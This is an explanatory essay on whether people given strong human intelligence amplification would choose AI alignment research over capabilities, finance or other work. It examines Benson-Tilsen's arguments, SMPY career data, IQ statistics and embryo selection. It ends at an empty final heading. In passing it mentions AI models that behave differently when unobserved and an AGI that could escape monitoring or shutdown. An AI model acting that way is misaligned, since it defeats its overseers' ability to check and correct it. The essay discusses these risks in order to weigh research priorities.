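# Career destinations of profoundly gifted people and whether enhanced researchers would choose alignment

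## The question and the terms it uses

Human intelligence amplification is any biological method that raises a living person's intelligence or the expected intelligence of a future child. Some people who expect humans to lose control of advanced AI hope that such methods would produce researchers able to prevent it. But enhanced people would presumably choose their own careers, and a mathematically gifted person today can go into finance, medicine, pure mathematics or building more powerful AI, which on this view makes the danger worse. If these methods produced many more exceptionally able people, what would they work on?

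An enhanced cohort is a group of people of similar age whose intelligence such a method has raised. No cohort has yet been enhanced to the degree people have in mind, so all the evidence is indirect. Much of it comes from people who were very able without enhancement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing critics of the AI industry, set out the hope in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on their website If Anyone Builds It. They think people could in principle make AI safe, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only sounds clever. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might succeed, they argue, if governments first shut down frontier AI development, giving them years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares picture a hand-picked team, visibly altruistic from the start, inside a well-designed institution.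 Recruiting such a team would already settle most of the question of which career its members would choose.

By contrast, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who works on amplification, assumes in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) that anyone who wants the enhancement can have it. "HIA" is his abbreviation for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" means existential risk. He thinks that reserving enhancement for the morally good would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught, and that open access is the stricter test of whether amplification makes the world safer. Under his assumption, what people do with their ability is up to them, their parents and employers.

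### Alignment and capabilities

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably pursue their intended goals. For example, a researcher might test whether a model that behaves well under observation behaves differently when it has evidence that nobody is checking. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more capable, regardless of the goals they pursue. An example is finding a way to halve the computing power needed to train a model to write software.

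A good deal of work belongs under both headings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. The method addresses an alignment problem because it gives a system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. It also helped to turn raw text predictors into assistants that follow instructions and that people would pay for. A researcher who spent five years on the method advanced both fields, so a career survey that lists her under only one is partly wrong.

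Job titles do little to distinguish the two kinds of researcher, since the big AI companies employ both and call many of them research scientists. Some people who contribute to capabilities don't work at an AI company at all. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen counts as capabilities research anything that adds to humanity's technical understanding of how to make AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). He places this research on a spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and scales them up in large, expensive training runs. Blue research is speculative and theoretical, and someone can do it with an ordinary computer and a few people to talk to. Employment records would show most Red research, but much Blue research could be done in a university mathematics department, where it would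 look like any other science.

Benson-Tilsen also assumes that capabilities research is always harmful, because it brings AGI closer. Many capabilities researchers would disagree. The definitions here don't depend on who is right, but if capabilities research were harmless, it would matter much less how many enhanced people went into it.

### How able is "exceptionally able"?

In the research literature, "profoundly gifted" means scoring in about the top 1 in 10,000 for one's age on a test of mathematical or verbal reasoning. Most current IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. If scores follow a normal curve, the top 1 in 10,000 begins about 3.72 standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of about 156 (100 + 3.72 × 15).

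Yet published descriptions often give 160 as the floor. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel and colleagues, 2016) uses that figure for the profoundly gifted members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which has followed more than 5,000 able Americans since the 1970s. Part of the gap comes from differences between test scales. The older Stanford-Binet test had a standard deviation of 16 (*Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scale*, encyclopedia entry), and on that scale the same rarity corresponds to an IQ of 159.5. Still older versions calculated IQ from the ratio of a child's mental age to actual age, which can give much higher scores for a precocious child. Ruf's *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* contrasts scores of that type with those from the test's fifth edition. Children of similar ability may therefore have scored 180 in one decade and 150 in another.

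The rest of the gap comes from how SMPY's researchers arrived at their IQs. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, followed 320 people who before the age of 13 had scored at least 700 on the mathematical part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or at least 630 on the verbal part. Their IQ figures are estimates from those SAT scores. They assumed that a combined score of 800 marked the top 1% in general intelligence, which is 2.32 standard deviations above average. They took 141 SAT points as one further standard deviation and multiplied the total by 16:

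IQ = 100 + 16 × (2.32 + (SAT total − 800) / 141)

The typical member of their mathematically tilted group, who scored 729 on the mathematical part and 473 on the verbal, has an estimate of about 183. The average estimate for all 320 was 186, and 99% of the estimates were above 160.

The threshold is better described as "top 1 in 10,000" or "about 156" than as 186. On a scale with a standard deviation of 16, a score of 186 corresponds to about 1 person in 26 million. The participants qualified between 1980 and 1983, when there were three to four million American twelve-year-olds each year, so those four years should have included perhaps one such child, not a few hundred. The error probably comes from the straight-line extrapolation from 800 upward, which went far past the point where anyone had checked it. The rarity is more reliable because it is based on how many children reached the cut-off.

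Even the rarity applies to only one kind of reasoning at a time. The mathematically tilted group, 185 of the 320, averaged 473 on the verbal part, well above other children in the talent search but far below the 630 needed to qualify on that part. A method that raised general intelligence might produce a different mix of abilities from the one SMPY selected, and in SMPY the mix was associated with what people chose to study.

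### What amplification would have to do

In this debate, "strong" amplification means a gain of 30 to 50 IQ points. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* describes this as moving from average to genius, or from genius to world-class genius. "Average to genius" slightly overstates the change, because an average person who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which about 1 person in 2,300 reaches unaided and which is still below the cutoff for profoundly gifted.

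Amplification would change the number of people with very high scores much more than it would change any one person's score. Among 10,000 ordinary people, one scores above 156. If a method raised the average of such a group by 30 points without changing the spread, more than 400 of the 10,000 would score above 156. With a gain of 50 points, roughly 3,500 would. Because strong amplification would make people at the level of today's profoundly gifted common, the careers of the profoundly gifted are a natural place to look for evidence.

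Benson-Tilsen (2024), in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, aims higher, for many people seven standard deviations above the average, a nominal IQ of 205. On a normal curve, about one person in a trillion reaches that level, so nobody alive today should be there. Evidence about people with an IQ of 156 would therefore apply only loosely.

Benson-Tilsen defines intelligence as the ability to solve any problem where thinking is the bottleneck, and he includes judgement, wisdom and understanding other people. But he concedes that a trait has to be measurable before anyone can raise it, which in practice means using IQ as a stand-in. His definition leaves out kindness, determination and conscientiousness. These traits could well determine whether someone takes a lower salary to work on a problem for the sake of strangers, and intelligence amplification as he describes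 it is not intended to change them.

Some of the candidate methods would act before birth: choosing among a couple's existing embryos, editing the genes of stem cells and growing a child from the result, or selecting among cells in a dish over several rounds before making an embryo. Others would act on adults: editing genes in brain cells, dosing the brain with signalling molecules that restore childlike learning, connecting distant brain areas with implanted electrodes, or transplanting lab-grown neurons. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* gives two or three standard deviations as an optimistic ceiling for adult gene editing, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. He guesses that implants would need more than a million connections to have a large effect, while current devices offer fewer than ten thousand. He expects the methods that act before birth to succeed,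 but the children would then have to grow up before they could contribute.

Choosing among embryos is the method already in use. According to *HIA and X-risk part 2*, as of January 2026 companies were screening embryos so that parents could lower their children's risk of disease. The screening relies on a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait. The same technique can be used to select for intelligence. Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* cites a score for IQ that explains a little over 12% of the variation between people. He rounds this down to one ninth, which makes the correlation between score and IQ one third. By this rough calculation, a genome that scores one standard deviation higher should raise IQ by a third of a standard deviation, or 5 points.

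Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise IQ by an estimated 5 to 6 points on average, compared with the average embryo in the group. With five embryos, the gain would be about 4 points. The spread of scores among siblings is about 0.7 times the spread among strangers. The best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 sibling standard deviations above the group's mean, which equals about 1.1 standard deviations among strangers. These gains are calculated from a formula rather than measured in children. They are probably too high, because the scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, and because not every embryo leads to a birth.

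So embryo selection is currently weak amplification, with a gain several times smaller than the 30 points at which strong amplification begins. At the same number of points per standard deviation, a gain of 50 points would take ten standard deviations on the score, which no couple will find among its own embryos. Benson-Tilsen thinks that repeated selection in the dish could reach ten, for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work, once someone learns to run the relevant kind of cell division in culture. He sees the main obstacle as a later step, putting the chemical marks on such a cell's DNA into the state that healthy development requires, which nobody fully knows how to do. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, he says he would welcome weak methods, but suspects that any method with good grounds for working could be developed into a strong one.

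### Where the question came from

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby coined the phrase "intelligence amplification", and Douglas Engelbart took it up in a 1962 report on how computers could help people with complex problems. People worried about superhuman AI later used it for biological enhancement, and by about 2013 they were arguing over whether smarter humans would help. One argument for enhancement was that safe AI might be so hard that only people with IQs above 200 could design it, while a field of merely very bright people could build unsafe AI by trial and error. The counterargument was that enhancement would spread to everybody and speed up all of science, including AI. Someone also asked whether recognising the importance of safe AI itself takes intelligence, in which case enhancement would bring in recruits. The sceptical reply was that enhanced people might just get better at being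 crazy.

Intelligence amplification has also been considered as an altruistic project. In March 2014, *Intelligence Amplification Interview* (Grace, 2014) announced a summary of a conversation that Grace and Ryan Carey had on the subject with the writer Gwern Branwen.

Two posts by Benson-Tilsen drew attention to the question of careers. He had assumed that more brainpower was good for humanity, but after he began working on amplification, several people asked him whether it would simply supply more smart people to build dangerous AI. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues that amplification would lower the risk on balance, though he grants that the worry is valid. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2026, collects every opposing argument he could think of. He does not believe all of them, but says that some give him real pause.

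The second post also narrows the question to whether amplification would speed up dangerous AI work more than the work that makes AI safe. Amplification would speed up nearly every kind of research, so a count of enhanced people in AI companies is little help by itself in answering this. Benson-Tilsen lists several ways people's choices could favor one kind of work over the other. Intelligence might bring certain interests with it, or the families who opt for enhancement might be unusual to begin with. People who know they are enhanced might think differently about what they ought to do with their lives. Society also pays for some kinds of work far more readily than for others.

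There are three proposed answers to whether enhanced researchers would choose alignment. The first is that most would go into AI capabilities, finance and other technology work, as gifted people are said to do already, for the money, status and puzzles. The second is that greater ability would itself turn people toward alignment, because they would understand the danger sooner and find it harder to explain away. The third is that the majority's choice hardly matters, because the alignment field is so small and so short of good ideas that a small share of an enhanced cohort would be enough.

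## The case that most enhanced people would work elsewhere

*HIA and X-risk part 2* gives the fullest statement of the pessimistic view. Benson-Tilsen, who wants amplification to succeed, collected these arguments against his own position and doesn't endorse them all. In March 2026, his *New cause area* still urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to put more resources into amplification. The arguments could still be right, and four of them bear directly on careers.

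### Money and status

The simplest argument is that AI companies offer high pay and prestige. Benson-Tilsen applies this mainly to Red research, which scales up proven ideas in large training runs. He thinks brilliance helps less with this work than with theory, because progress is less limited by the need for very difficult ideas. But Red research still attracts brilliant people, and he expects the attraction to reinforce itself. As AI systems improve, more industries find uses for them, investors put in more money, and the field gains social standing.

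Companies can also seek out recruits. The few organisations that do red research have large budgets, and Benson-Tilsen suspects they would pursue enhanced people more deliberately and effectively than most other employers. He doubts public disapproval would prevent this, since a large salary tends to outweigh mild or moderate stigma.

This is plausible, but trading firms want the same people, so high pay could just as well draw an enhanced mathematician out of AI altogether. The big AI companies also hire alignment researchers. Money and status would favour capabilities over alignment only if capabilities jobs paid more or carried more prestige, and measuring that gap would require pay data.

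### A taste for puzzles

The work itself attracts people to Blue research, which is speculative and theoretical. Benson-Tilsen suggests that very smart people may prefer technical, ambitious, puzzle-like work that involves computers and can be done alone. AGI research has all of these features. Benson-Tilsen also expects amplification to speed up Blue research more than Red, because Blue research lacks hard ideas more than anything else.

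Very smart children often have few peers, and *HIA and X-risk part 1* speculates that this leads some of them to prefer projects that have large effects and need nobody's help or permission. To such a person, AI looks exciting compared with other things one person could do alone, but it might look less exciting compared with what a large scientific community could do together. The paper also speculates that stifling schools and bullying leave some clever children so disillusioned with society that they end up trying to build AGI. Its author does not know whether this is true of 4% of them or 40%.

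If a lack of peers is the cause, amplification would partly fix it, because a child in a large enhanced cohort would grow up among many others of similar ability. Benson-Tilsen hopes that such children would rather do science together than try to build a machine scientist. But in part 2 he considers a worse possibility, that an early cohort forms a close community and crowds into AGI research instead of spreading out over many fields. There is no evidence about which outcome is more likely.

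The taste for puzzles also doesn't single out capabilities research. Number theory, cryptography and the more mathematical parts of alignment are also technical, puzzle-like and possible to do alone, so people who like puzzles would need some further reason to choose capabilities. Benson-Tilsen says capabilities researchers can usually try an idea and see whether it works, while alignment researchers often can't. He uses this mainly to argue that alignment absorbs talent less well, but it could also draw people who enjoy puzzles to capabilities, since they presumably enjoy finding out whether they got the answer right.

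### Rewards for local success

Benson-Tilsen also argues that society mostly rewards people for things that someone wants now, and rarely for altruism that brings benefits in the distant future. This would apply even if AI companies paid no better than anyone else. His examples of unrewarded choices are doing alignment research, deciding to stop AGI research, and deciding to regulate it. If alignment succeeded, everyone would benefit, including people who had done nothing to help, and the researchers would receive only a tiny part of the value.

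He also thinks there is an indirect effect, which he explains with the stag hunt game. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone does best by sharing a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should go after a hare. Working toward a good long-term future is like hunting the stag. When people see fraud and injustice rewarded, they stop expecting others to cooperate and have less reason to cooperate themselves. And someone who has given up on a good future has less to lose if AI ends it, so the thrill and money of AGI research become more tempting.

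Higher intelligence doesn't change these payoffs. A smarter hunter who expects to be alone still chases hares, and probably catches more of them. So this argument seems to apply better to an enhanced cohort than the one about puzzles, which depends on enhanced people having the tastes of today's gifted. But it's less specific, because it implies that enhanced people would do whatever society rewards, which could be medicine or finance as easily as AI.

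In part 1, Benson-Tilsen answers that if society steers many of its smartest people into dangerous work, then fixing society is a very hard problem, and solving it may take more brainpower. That is true, but the people with the extra brainpower would have to choose to work on fixing society, and society doesn't reward that work much either. He also doubts the sincerity of many people who raise the objection, because anyone who believed that society turns ability into harm should be trying to find out why. Some of them may be insincere, but their objection could still be right.

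### People join despite the warnings

The last argument starts from an observed trend, whereas the previous three are mostly conjectures about motives. Red research has grown a great deal in recent years, while warnings that AGI could kill everyone were already widespread. Benson-Tilsen infers that enhanced children who grew up with both the warnings and the prospect of very high pay might tend to choose the higher-paying work.

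This seems to be the best evidence on his list, because people who work at an AI company have had a better chance than most to hear the warnings. Still, the field's growth reflects only the people who joined. If the warnings had kept away one candidate in four, companies could have hired someone else and the field could have grown anyway. The growth also doesn't explain why people joined. Some capabilities researchers think the warnings are mistaken, some expect somebody to build AGI regardless and would rather be among the builders, and some want the salary. If the warnings are correct, greater intelligence might change the minds of people who disbelieve them, but it would do little to reduce the desire for a high salary.

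### Eleven million people with IQs above 145

A commenter on part 2 made the pessimistic case by looking at what very intelligent people already do. The commenter is probably Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI strategy for many years, since someone else in the discussion mentions the commenter's time in cryptography research. Assuming their own IQ was 145, the commenter wrote that about 11 million living people are smarter and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter gave the example of Terence Tao, one of the most celebrated living mathematicians.

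The commenter added that it is now hard to believe these people have never thought about AI, though one could have supposed so ten years ago. The commenter concluded that "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, amplification would do little to relieve humanity's shortage of it, and could easily make matters worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

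The figure of 11 million is easy to reproduce. An IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above an average of 100, and on a normal curve 0.135% of people score higher. With a world population of about 8.2 billion:

8.2 billion × 0.00135 ≈ 11 million

Someone objected that the average IQ of 100 comes from the richest and healthiest countries, and that the world average is lower. With a cut-off this high, a small change in the average greatly changes the number of people above it. If the world average were 90, the cut-off would be 3.67 standard deviations above average, and only about 1 million people would be above it.

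The commenter then had AI models redo the estimate by region, which gave 7.5 million: 6.1 million in East Asia, 1.1 million in the West and 0.3 million everywhere else. This assumed an average of 105 across East Asia. Using 103 or 104 for China instead lowered the East Asian figure to 4.5 or 5.5 million, which would make the world total roughly 6 or 7 million. All of these numbers are shaky. The person who raised the objection noted that some Chinese data may come only from Shanghai and Beijing, and that most such biases push the estimate upward.

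The corrections only slightly weaken the argument, though. If 1,000 people with IQs above 145 worked on AI risk, they would be 1 in 11,000 of the group by the highest estimate of the group's size and 1 in 1,000 by the lowest, and "almost none" would be a fair description in both cases.

The inference about intelligence is weaker, because it needs a comparison with everybody else. Suppose another 1,000 people, all with IQs below 145, work on AI risk. They would be about 1 in 8 million of the rest of humanity. Even if 11 million people are above the cut-off, they would then be about 700 times as likely to work on the problem. These head-counts are only illustrative, and part of any real gap would come from employers who select for ability. But intelligence can be strongly related to working on AI risk even if only a tiny fraction of very intelligent people do it.

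Few people of any ability work on any one problem. Very few of the 11 million develop malaria vaccines, and very few do AI capabilities research. The base rate therefore supports the claim that most enhanced people would do something other than alignment, but not that most of them would make AI more dangerous.

### Benson-Tilsen's reply

Benson-Tilsen tentatively answered that strategic competence is one of a class of rare abilities that humanity needs and mostly lacks. The others include solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups, wisdom, and a thorough understanding of how other people think and feel. He guesses that each requires high intelligence together with high levels of other traits, which nobody has yet identified. Without those traits, a person with an IQ of 145 might never take up the problem. He thinks additional IQ still greatly increases what someone with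 those traits can achieve.

He also thinks intelligence can partly make up for the missing traits. A very smart person with little natural feel for other people can learn to understand them through hard work. But it takes a lot of intelligence to make up for a small lack of another trait, and this works only for people who have absorbed enough of the right ideas from the culture around them. He concludes that amplification would still be very valuable, and that it would also be worth learning how to encourage the other traits, for instance through good parenting.

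Some evidence suggests that good judgement takes more than intelligence. *Against the smarts fetish*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research that found very little relation between intelligence and the size of myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of what one already believes. If that holds for beliefs about AI, a brilliant capabilities researcher would be about as likely as anyone else to explain away an unwelcome argument.

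The part of the reply about the benefits of more IQ has less support. In *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen claims that raising a person's IQ from 130 to 160 increases their expected benefit to the world much more than raising it from 100 to 130, but he marks the claim "citation needed". It's a reasonable guess, but his answer to the base-rate argument relies on a similar claim.

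If he is right, and the unknown traits occur in 1 person in 1,000 regardless of IQ, an enhanced cohort of a million people would contain about 1,000 with both the traits and high intelligence. The other 999,000 would be more capable but would not have better strategic judgement, unless their intelligence partly made up for the missing traits. On these assumptions, the reply implies that most enhanced people would work on something else, and that the value of amplification would depend on what the 1,000 could do.

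### Unwilling, unaware or without a job to go to

In the base-rate argument, the absence of these 11 million people counts as a failure of judgement, but there are other explanations with different implications for an enhanced cohort.

Some of the 11 million may not know about the problem. Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but fewer people have encountered a detailed argument that it could escape human control, and fewer still have heard that they personally could help. The commenter concluded that more than half of the people above 145 live in China, where much of the English-language writing on the subject may never have reached them. The 11 million also include children, retired people, and surgeons and engineers who chose their careers decades ago. An enhanced cohort that grew up hearing about AI risk would already know about the problem when choosing careers. If ignorance explains much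 of the base rate, a larger share of the cohort than of the 11 million should work on the problem.

Unwillingness is a more discouraging explanation, since better information wouldn't remove it. It probably applies to some people. Tao, for example, has discussed AI in public, mostly as a tool for mathematics, so he almost certainly knows about the field. But he may think the danger is small, someone else is better placed to work on it, or mathematics matters more to him. We can't tell which of these reasons applies from one person's career, or from a count of 11 million people who mostly never faced the choice. The people who joined AI companies despite the warnings are better evidence of unwillingness, because they at least chose between jobs in the same field.

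Even people who want to work on AI risk need someone to pay them. Suppose the world had 2,000 paid positions in the field. If all 11 million applied, at most 1 in 5,500 could get a job, so almost none of them would work there even though all were willing. The number of qualified applicants turned away would be a much better measure of willingness than the number employed.

The kind of job may matter as much as the number of jobs. One suggestion for getting more mathematicians to work on alignment is to promise 80% of a group of new PhDs a research position for three to five years, then give 80% of those researchers tenure. About 64% of the group would end up with a permanent job. The reasoning is that mathematicians who cared most about money would already be in finance, and that many of the rest want a secure position before they turn 35. The supporting example is France, which pays its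 researchers modestly and remains strong in mathematics. If this is right, an enhanced mathematician who took the danger seriously might still choose an ordinary university post over a two-year alignment grant.

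## The case that greater ability would turn people toward alignment

Benson-Tilsen thinks that people able enough to see the danger could change what they work on because of it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* gives four arguments for this. He wrote the essay under a lot of time pressure and plans to publish fuller reasoning, so readers have to supply some of the premises.

### Working out the consequences

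People who are better at thinking things through should see sooner where AGI research leads:

1. AGI would kill everyone, including its builders, unless somebody had first solved alignment.
2. Most leaders of capabilities research don't want everyone to die.
3. Abler people work out consequences more easily, and sufficiently able people would work out premise 1.
4. So sufficiently able capabilities researchers would not want to build AGI.

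Benson-Tilsen's example is the start of a pandemic. Someone who has played with exponentials since the age of eight sees the first thousand cases and an estimate of R, the number of people each case infects, and knows at once how afraid to be and how soon. If R is 2.5, then after ten rounds of infection the number of new cases is:

1,000 × 2.5^10 ≈ 9.5 million

At five days a round, that is about seven weeks away. He expects very able people to grasp AGI just as immediately. They would see how many different values an AI could have and how fast it could modify itself, and conclude that nobody could monitor it or shut it down.

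The pandemic is an easier case, though, because the person in the example puts a measured number into a model that earlier epidemics have tested, and nobody has measured anything like R for AGI. So premise 3 holds only if the danger is real and can also be discovered by thought. Benson-Tilsen more or less has to accept this, because the same essay describes AGI as a problem that humanity gets one attempt at, where nobody would survive a failed experiment to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, argue that thought can sometimes make such discoveries. Their example is Einstein, who worked out general relativity long before anyone could see satellite clocks drift. They add that he had some evidence to go on, and that genius of this kind is rare even among the best scientists.

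It's also unclear whether a lack of ability is what keeps people from choosing alignment now. *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the basic case for AI danger "simple": developers don't know how to give an AI specific goals, they have been adding superficial tendencies to comply, and AI is getting smarter quickly. Today's capabilities researchers can surely follow this case. If they carry on anyway, they either reject it or have some other reason, and more intelligence might not change either. Benson-Tilsen could answer that following an argument is different from feeling its force, as his pandemic-watcher does. That seems right, but his argument would then depend on a kind of intuition that IQ tests may not measure.

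The argument also has a gap between premises 2 and 4. A researcher might agree that AGI would kill everyone and still expect a rival to build it. One resignation would barely change the likelihood of that, and an abler researcher would see this too. The argument works better for the head of a company, who could slow a whole research programme. Benson-Tilsen does aim it at leaders, but he claims only that having smarter ones is "plausibly better".

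### If the danger isn't real

Anyone who rejects premise 1 should expect abler people to reject it too, and to conclude that capabilities work is fine. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the AI company Mechanize, take this kind of view. They looked for a standard version of their critics' argument that their work will destroy the world. They found no text that unites the AI safety community, so they chose the nearest thing, Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence. Their complaint, reflected in the title someone gave the essay when reposting it on LessWrong, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, is that a prediction no observation could disprove gives nobody a reason to stop.

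These three have read the warnings closely enough to write a reply, so ignorance doesn't explain their choice of work. If they are right, an enhanced person would find the book's flaws faster than they did. Enhancement would then produce more capabilities researchers with a clear conscience, and that would do no harm.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, makes a similar charge, describing the book's case as a string of thought experiments with a definition of intelligence that already contains the conclusion. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, is less dismissive. But even if the danger is real, unsettled questions are a problem for the foresight argument, because equally able people could go on disagreeing if thought alone can't settle them. An enhanced researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%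 might stop, or might accept the risk for the sake of curing cancer, and we can't tell which from premise 2.

Barnett and his co-authors also earn their living from the work they defend. This doesn't make them wrong, but one would expect people in that situation to reason badly.

### Whether clever people can fool themselves

The main objection to the foresight argument is that clever people are also clever at making excuses. Benson-Tilsen calls it "Sinclair's Razor", after the novelist Upton Sinclair, who remarked that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it. Benson-Tilsen grants that even very smart people talk themselves into false beliefs. His answer in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that self-deception has limits, and that understanding pushes against it:

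1. People easily excuse a danger that is abstract, distant or hard to check, and rarely excuse one that is concrete and near.
2. How concrete a danger seems depends on how well a person understands it.
3. Abler people would understand the danger from AGI better.
4. So abler people would find it harder to excuse.

Few people jump off a roof believing they can fly. Most would also recoil from a needle that had just been in the arm of someone with HIV. The virus is invisible and its transmission is an abstract idea, but they understand the idea well enough to be afraid.

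Benson-Tilsen has a good reply to someone who says that greater ability can't help, but not to someone who doubts that it would help on balance. The reply shows that something counteracts rationalising, but the conclusion also needs this effect to grow faster with ability than the skill at making excuses does. The needle is weak evidence for that, because people of average intelligence fear it too. They learned about HIV from schools and health campaigns, after many people had visibly died. If teaching and visible deaths are what make a danger concrete, extra IQ might add little. The research that found almost no relation between intelligence and myside bias suggests that the two effects roughly cancel, at least over the ordinary range of ability.

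Today's scientists get attached to their pet theories and give them up only after reality has refuted them several times, if then. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares blame this on a lack of care and self-awareness, which they don't consider inevitable. They suggest that people a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann "might notice when they were rationalizing", and might correct for it so well that their ideas worked whenever they expected them to. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about the ability to solve alignment, not the choice to work on it, but the same self-awareness would presumably help people notice when they were rationalizing a decision to stay in a well-paid job.

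This is a guess about people who don't exist, and it applies only to the very top of an enhanced cohort. A person who went from an IQ of 110 to 150 would still be far less able than von Neumann. Yudkowsky and Soares also want enhancement to proceed slowly, so that any change in people's motives stays manageable, and they concede that it's reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Ability might even make things worse. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that extremely smart people could become enamoured of their own abilities because they are the smartest people around, and stop listening to anyone else. Such a person could understand the danger and still conclude that they were the one to handle it. He compares raising IQ without wisdom to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult, which would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

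He replies in part 1 that judgement and wisdom are difficult cognitive tasks, and that even values depend on understanding, so intelligence should help with all of them. It probably does, though the child in his own analogy suggests it may not help enough. A commenter on *New cause area* proposed giving free cognitive upgrades only to people who also accepted a moral one, such as more empathy or less bias. That would address the objection directly, but it would require a second technology for traits that are much harder to measure than IQ.

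### The example of smarter critics

Benson-Tilsen calls his third argument "Proof by Intimidation". It concerns the effect that enhanced people would have on everybody else:

1. Capabilities researchers can dismiss warnings because they are very smart and know AI, while their critics, however smart, supposedly don't.
2. Amplification would produce many people who were obviously smarter than these researchers and also knew more about AI.
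3. Almost all of those people would say that AGI is extremely dangerous and that nobody should build it.
4. So capabilities researchers would find it harder to keep up their morale, and harder to recruit and work with others.

This argument is attractive partly because it doesn't need most of the cohort to make good choices. It could hold even if less able members were open to offers from AI companies, as *HIA and X-risk part 1* allows, so long as the ablest spoke out and made the work seem less acceptable.

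But premise 3 is the conclusion of the foresight argument with "almost all" added, so this argument fails if the foresight argument does. Even a modest split among the most able people would badly weaken it. If 70% of them condemned AGI research, companies could still recruit from the other 30% and quote them whenever someone raised the alarm. AI researchers already resign and sign open letters over the danger, and companies keep hiring.

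Premise 2 assumes that people would recognise and respect the critics' ability. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes more from authority and trust than from cleverness. A 25-year-old with an IQ of 190 who had never trained a large model might have little authority or trust in an AI company. The quickest way to earn them would be to do capabilities research for some years.

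Deference also has drawbacks. *The problem of graceful deference* rates Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on AI risk, but suggests that because people worried about AI deferred to him, they put too much into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build AGI. An enhanced cohort might have even more influence. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that its members could all take the same position, check each other's mistakes less, and wrongly persuade society to let them pursue AGI themselves. He also thinks that existing AI companies might speed up if they expected smarter critics, so that no one could replace or stop them in time. The example set by the ablest people could therefore turn others toward alignment or away from it, depending on what the ablest concluded.

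### Better childhoods

The argument from upbringing doesn't need anyone to reason correctly about AI:

1. Some able children turn to AGI because school, bullying or a lack of peers has put them off working with other people.
2. Amplification would make society richer and very able children more common, so that such children had better schools and more company.
3. So fewer of them would turn to AGI.

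Benson-Tilsen describes a few ways this might happen. A clever child who is disrespected at school may spitefully choose whatever field is furthest from academia. Clever children may also be quicker to see what a rule implies and more inclined to follow it, so it may hurt them more to find that adults only pretend to follow rules. That hurt could contribute to the disillusionment that he thinks leads some of them to AGI.

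He offers no study in support, and it's unclear whether his guess of 4% or 40% refers to bright children or to the people trying to build AGI. If he means the latter, and better childhoods prevented half of these cases, the supply of AGI researchers would fall by between 2% and 20%, and a 2% drop would hardly matter.

Timing is also a problem, because the first few thousand enhanced children would be scattered over several countries with few enhanced classmates, and they would grow up before amplification had made anyone much richer. Benson-Tilsen cites the centuries-long trend toward better health, more leisure and less war as evidence that abundance improves society. But capabilities research has grown fastest in some of the richest societies in history.

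A taste for solitary, high-leverage projects, like a taste for puzzles, can lead people to work on alignment as well as on AGI. If happier children lost that taste, both fields might lose recruits.

### Leaving capabilities and joining alignment

The four arguments give people reasons not to build AGI, but people who accept them won't necessarily go into alignment research. Suppose that 1,000 members of an enhanced cohort would have gone into capabilities research, and that these arguments dissuaded half of them. If all 500 went into medicine, the danger would grow more slowly, but alignment would gain no researchers. If one in ten chose alignment, it would gain 50.

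Someone who gave up capabilities research would have many other options. Many people say they want AGI because it would cure diseases and make everyone richer. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that a world with millions of geniuses could get these things without AGI, which weakens the motive to build it. This is a good reason to leave an AI company, but it favors moving to biology rather than alignment.

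To choose alignment, people would also have to think that the problem can be solved and that they could help solve it. Foresight might make them doubt both, since Benson-Tilsen expects the most able people to work out for themselves that alignment is very hard. Someone who concluded this could reasonably decide to campaign for a ban on AGI instead.

Yudkowsky's career includes both steps. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he began by trying to build AGI, realised that it might be uncontrollable and deadly, and switched to making AI safe. But he is one person, and we know about him because he made the switch. Transformer adds that others found his warnings about how powerful AI could become "intoxicating", then discusses the young Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI. Learning how powerful AGI could be can give people a reason to build it themselves as well as to fear it.

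Yudkowsky and Soares's plan avoids much of this problem because the AI companies would have shut down before any enhanced person chose a career. Alignment would still compete with medicine and mathematics for the most able people, but not with salaries at OpenAI or Meta.

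## The case that a small share would be enough

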